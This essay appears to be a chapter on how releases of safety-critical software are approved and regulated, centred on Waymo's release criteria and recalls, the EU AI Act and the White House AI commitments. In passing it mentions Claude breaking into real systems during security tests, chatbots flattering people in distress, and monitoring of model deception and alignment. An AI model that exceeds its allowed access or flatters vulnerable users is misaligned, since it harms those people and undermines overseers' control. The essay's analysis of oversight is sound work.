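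The decision to release is therefore mostly the company's. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has described its process in unusual detail. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria. Waymo applies them to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Six of them concern mainly how the car drives or what happens after release:

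| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the car responds when others cause danger, compared with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or delays other traffic |
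| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and how often the car breaks priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Field safety | Dangers that appear in service, with the power to suspend all or part of it |

The other six cover equipment and software hazards, cybersecurity, formal requirements, rare situations that could cause severe injuries, unresolved bugs, and the tracking of known risks.

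Waymo can't establish safety from road miles alone. Ruling out a rate above one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death, by the formula for clean runs given earlier, and an update would restart the count. Waymo therefore predicts its collision rate by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they might have turned out.

Each criterion has an owner, who proposes a target before the evaluation begins and later reports the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision, and a safety board approves the targets and the release. The board also decides how quickly the release reaches the fleet, how many miles the cars may drive and how Waymo divides those miles between cities.

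Limiting the miles a release can drive before its next review limits the harm from an undetected fault, just as limiting a canary's traffic does. If a fault injured somebody once per million miles, the expected number of injuries before the review would be 0.2 with a limit of 200,000 miles and five with a limit of five million. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), monitoring after release checks performance against the same measures that justified the approval.

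The airline rejects a version that clearly breaks its refund limit, whatever else has improved, whereas Waymo's board forms an overall judgement. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion formally takes priority over the others, and that failing a single one seldom decides the outcome. A single event has nevertheless blocked a release in the past. An overall judgement is reasonable when the criteria measure overlapping risks, but it also makes it easier for the board to excuse a weakness elsewhere when collision figures are strong.

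Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is, because the paper gives no numerical targets. It says industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use.

### A recall for passing school buses

In US law, a recall is a formal process for repairing a safety defect, and the repair can be a software update. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and updates them remotely, so nobody has to take a car to a garage or write to an owner. Waymo can finish the repair before it files the recall.

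US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo disclosed that its cars had sometimes stopped correctly and then driven on while the lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the faulty software release |
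| Mid-September | Waymo deployed the release broadly |
| September 22 | The first known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in passed school buses |
| October 30 | A safety committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo deployed the fix in stages |
| December 2 | The safety board decided to conduct a recall |

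A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. The fix made the cars put staying stopped for a school bus ahead of clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault.

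The recall report doesn't explain how the August release got through testing. The fault came from an old feature and a new one interacting, so separate tests of each could have passed. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would also have passed, because the mistake came later. The memory fault in Claude Code likewise did damage only on the turns after the first one. The season may also have mattered, because cars testing new software in July meet few school buses.

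The fault also shows how two of Waymo's criteria can conflict. A car that clears the road more quickly will do better on impeded progress but may do worse on the rules of the road. An overall judgement can miss this kind of trade-off unless somebody tests situations where the criteria conflict.

### When a recall doesn't end the problem

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally. In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, the day Waymo wrote to reassure the district that software updates were in place. Waymo did not finish deploying the fix until November 17, so some of those cars may have been running the old software.

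That can't explain a case in Austin on January 12, 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

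The software had stopped the car and asked for help, but the person gave the wrong answer. A release test that covers only the software would miss this error. Waymo could require the car to stay where it is whenever its cameras still detect flashing lights, whatever the person says. The airline has the same weakness if its assistant correctly passes on an emergency but a tired employee closes the conversation.

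In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to notice and report the offence, so some vehicles may have passed school buses illegally without being cited.

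A second repair was less successful. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars entered closed freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco. Some missed the closure signs, and others drove between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19, began updating the software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

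The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. But Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. No one was hurt. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and that the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

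Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, the ban could increase total crashes, because some passengers will travel in cars driven by people instead. But a road crew can't learn much about its own risk from an average over all trips. The workers gain nothing from the ride and didn't choose to share a closed lane with a robotaxi, so a regulator has good reason to judge safety around road crews separately.

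Restricting the service is also much quicker than repairing the software. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40-mph road, slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo began keeping its cars away from roads at risk of flooding that same day, using weather controls and map changes. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to describe that repair in an amended report.

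Even though these recalls were filed after the fault was fixed, they created a public record of what went wrong and gave NHTSA a specific promise to check. The agency is now asking whether the 2025 recall's remedy worked, which it couldn't do if there had been no recall.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product duties on systems it calls high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. An assistant that handles airline refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

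The Act requires developers to set a failure limit and write it down, but it sets no general limit and mostly leaves the choice to them. Technical standards may narrow that choice. Under Article 9, developers must test against measures and probability thresholds that they defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and robustness includes coping with errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers must also state the accuracy levels, and how they measured them, in the instructions for use.

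High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, either the developer or an outside body does the assessment. A new one is required after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

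This resembles the FDA's plan, and the ultrasound maker could use much of the same evidence for both. It would still have to satisfy each set of rules separately.

After sale, the developer must follow a written monitoring plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs. It must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. Fifteen days is short compared with Waymo's timeline for the school bus fault, but the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the Act's definition of serious. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone might not meet that definition.

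Most of these duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the products. The delay gives standards bodies time to explain what "appropriate" accuracy means for particular systems, but it also leaves people without these protections for another 12 to 16 months.

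The AI Act leaves driverless cars largely to EU vehicle rules. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU rules for automated driving and a related United Nations regulation both use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. This baseline is easy to understand and stops regulators from demanding perfection from machines while accepting much worse from people. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on a recall.

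Human performance is a poor limit for things people do badly, however. In the Austin incident of January 12, five other vehicles passed the same school bus. A robotaxi that matched those drivers would endanger the children getting on, so for some functions the limit should be based on the harm a failure could cause, not on what people commonly do.

### The White House commitments

The United States has no equivalent of FDA review for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (owned by SpaceX).

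The accord gave no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, according to a Reuters report of December 4, 2026, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

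These commitments don't appear to cover ordinary product failures. The White House describes the controls as monitoring models' alignment in "critical areas" so that the models don't access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. That description fits the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests, but not a coding assistant that forgets its earlier reasoning or a chatbot that pays the wrong refund. It's less clear whether the commitments cover a chatbot that flatters people in distress. An auditor asked to "monitor model safety" could reasonably examine that behavior, but the published commitments don't require it.

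They also apply only to the six companies, not to the businesses that build on their models. If the airline gave its assistant a bad prompt, OpenAI's or Anthropic's auditor would have no reason to see it.

The audits could still settle some questions left open earlier, such as what deception score would stop an OpenAI launch. How much the public learns will depend on whether the companies publish the results. These auditors will work for the companies they examine, and the announced commitments don't let them stop a release, whereas an FDA reviewer can refuse to authorise a device.

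### Does advance approval slow the repairs?

Developers often object that requiring a regulator to approve every update would delay fixes as well as faulty updates. In the school bus case, Waymo took 18 days from ordering its fix to installing it on the last car. If the fix had first needed a 90-day review, and cars had kept passing Austin's buses 1.5 times a week, they would have passed about 19 more buses in that city alone.

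The review might have prevented the fault, but only if a reviewer had thought to ask for a test in which a car waits for a school bus until the bus turns off its lights. Waymo's engineers apparently didn't run a test that caught the fault, and a regulator with fewer staff and less data could easily have missed it too.

Waymo released the school bus and construction-zone fixes quickly, without waiting for federal approval, but within months there were more incidents of both kinds. A reviewer who asked for evidence that the whole service, including remote assistants, would now stop for school buses might have delayed the first fix but improved it.

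A predetermined plan removes part of the delay, because the regulator reviews the test before the maker needs it. It works best for changes that the maker can foresee, such as retraining on more scans, but the repair for an unexpected fault is often hard to foresee. Waymo could have had a plan for improving its predictions of other drivers, but that plan would probably not have included a new rule for choosing between two kinds of caution. A plan broad enough to cover any repair would also allow changes that introduce new faults. The August release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, which is the sort of routine improvement that a plan might have approved.

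Makers can deal with much of the remaining delay by disabling the dangerous function first. Waymo needed no approval to leave the freeways or avoid flooded roads, and it could have kept its cars off school bus routes at pick-up times while engineers worked on the fix. But passengers lose a service under such restrictions, and some may choose a more dangerous way to travel. Some products also can't be restricted this way. A hospital can't simply switch off the only software that warns of a failing heart, so regulators need a fast route for urgent repairs to such devices, with a full review afterwards.

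The strength of the objection therefore depends on what people can use in the meantime. A few weeks of review does little harm compared with an injury if people have a safe alternative. Without one, the delay can also injure people, and the regulator should count those injuries as carefully as the ones a bad update would cause.
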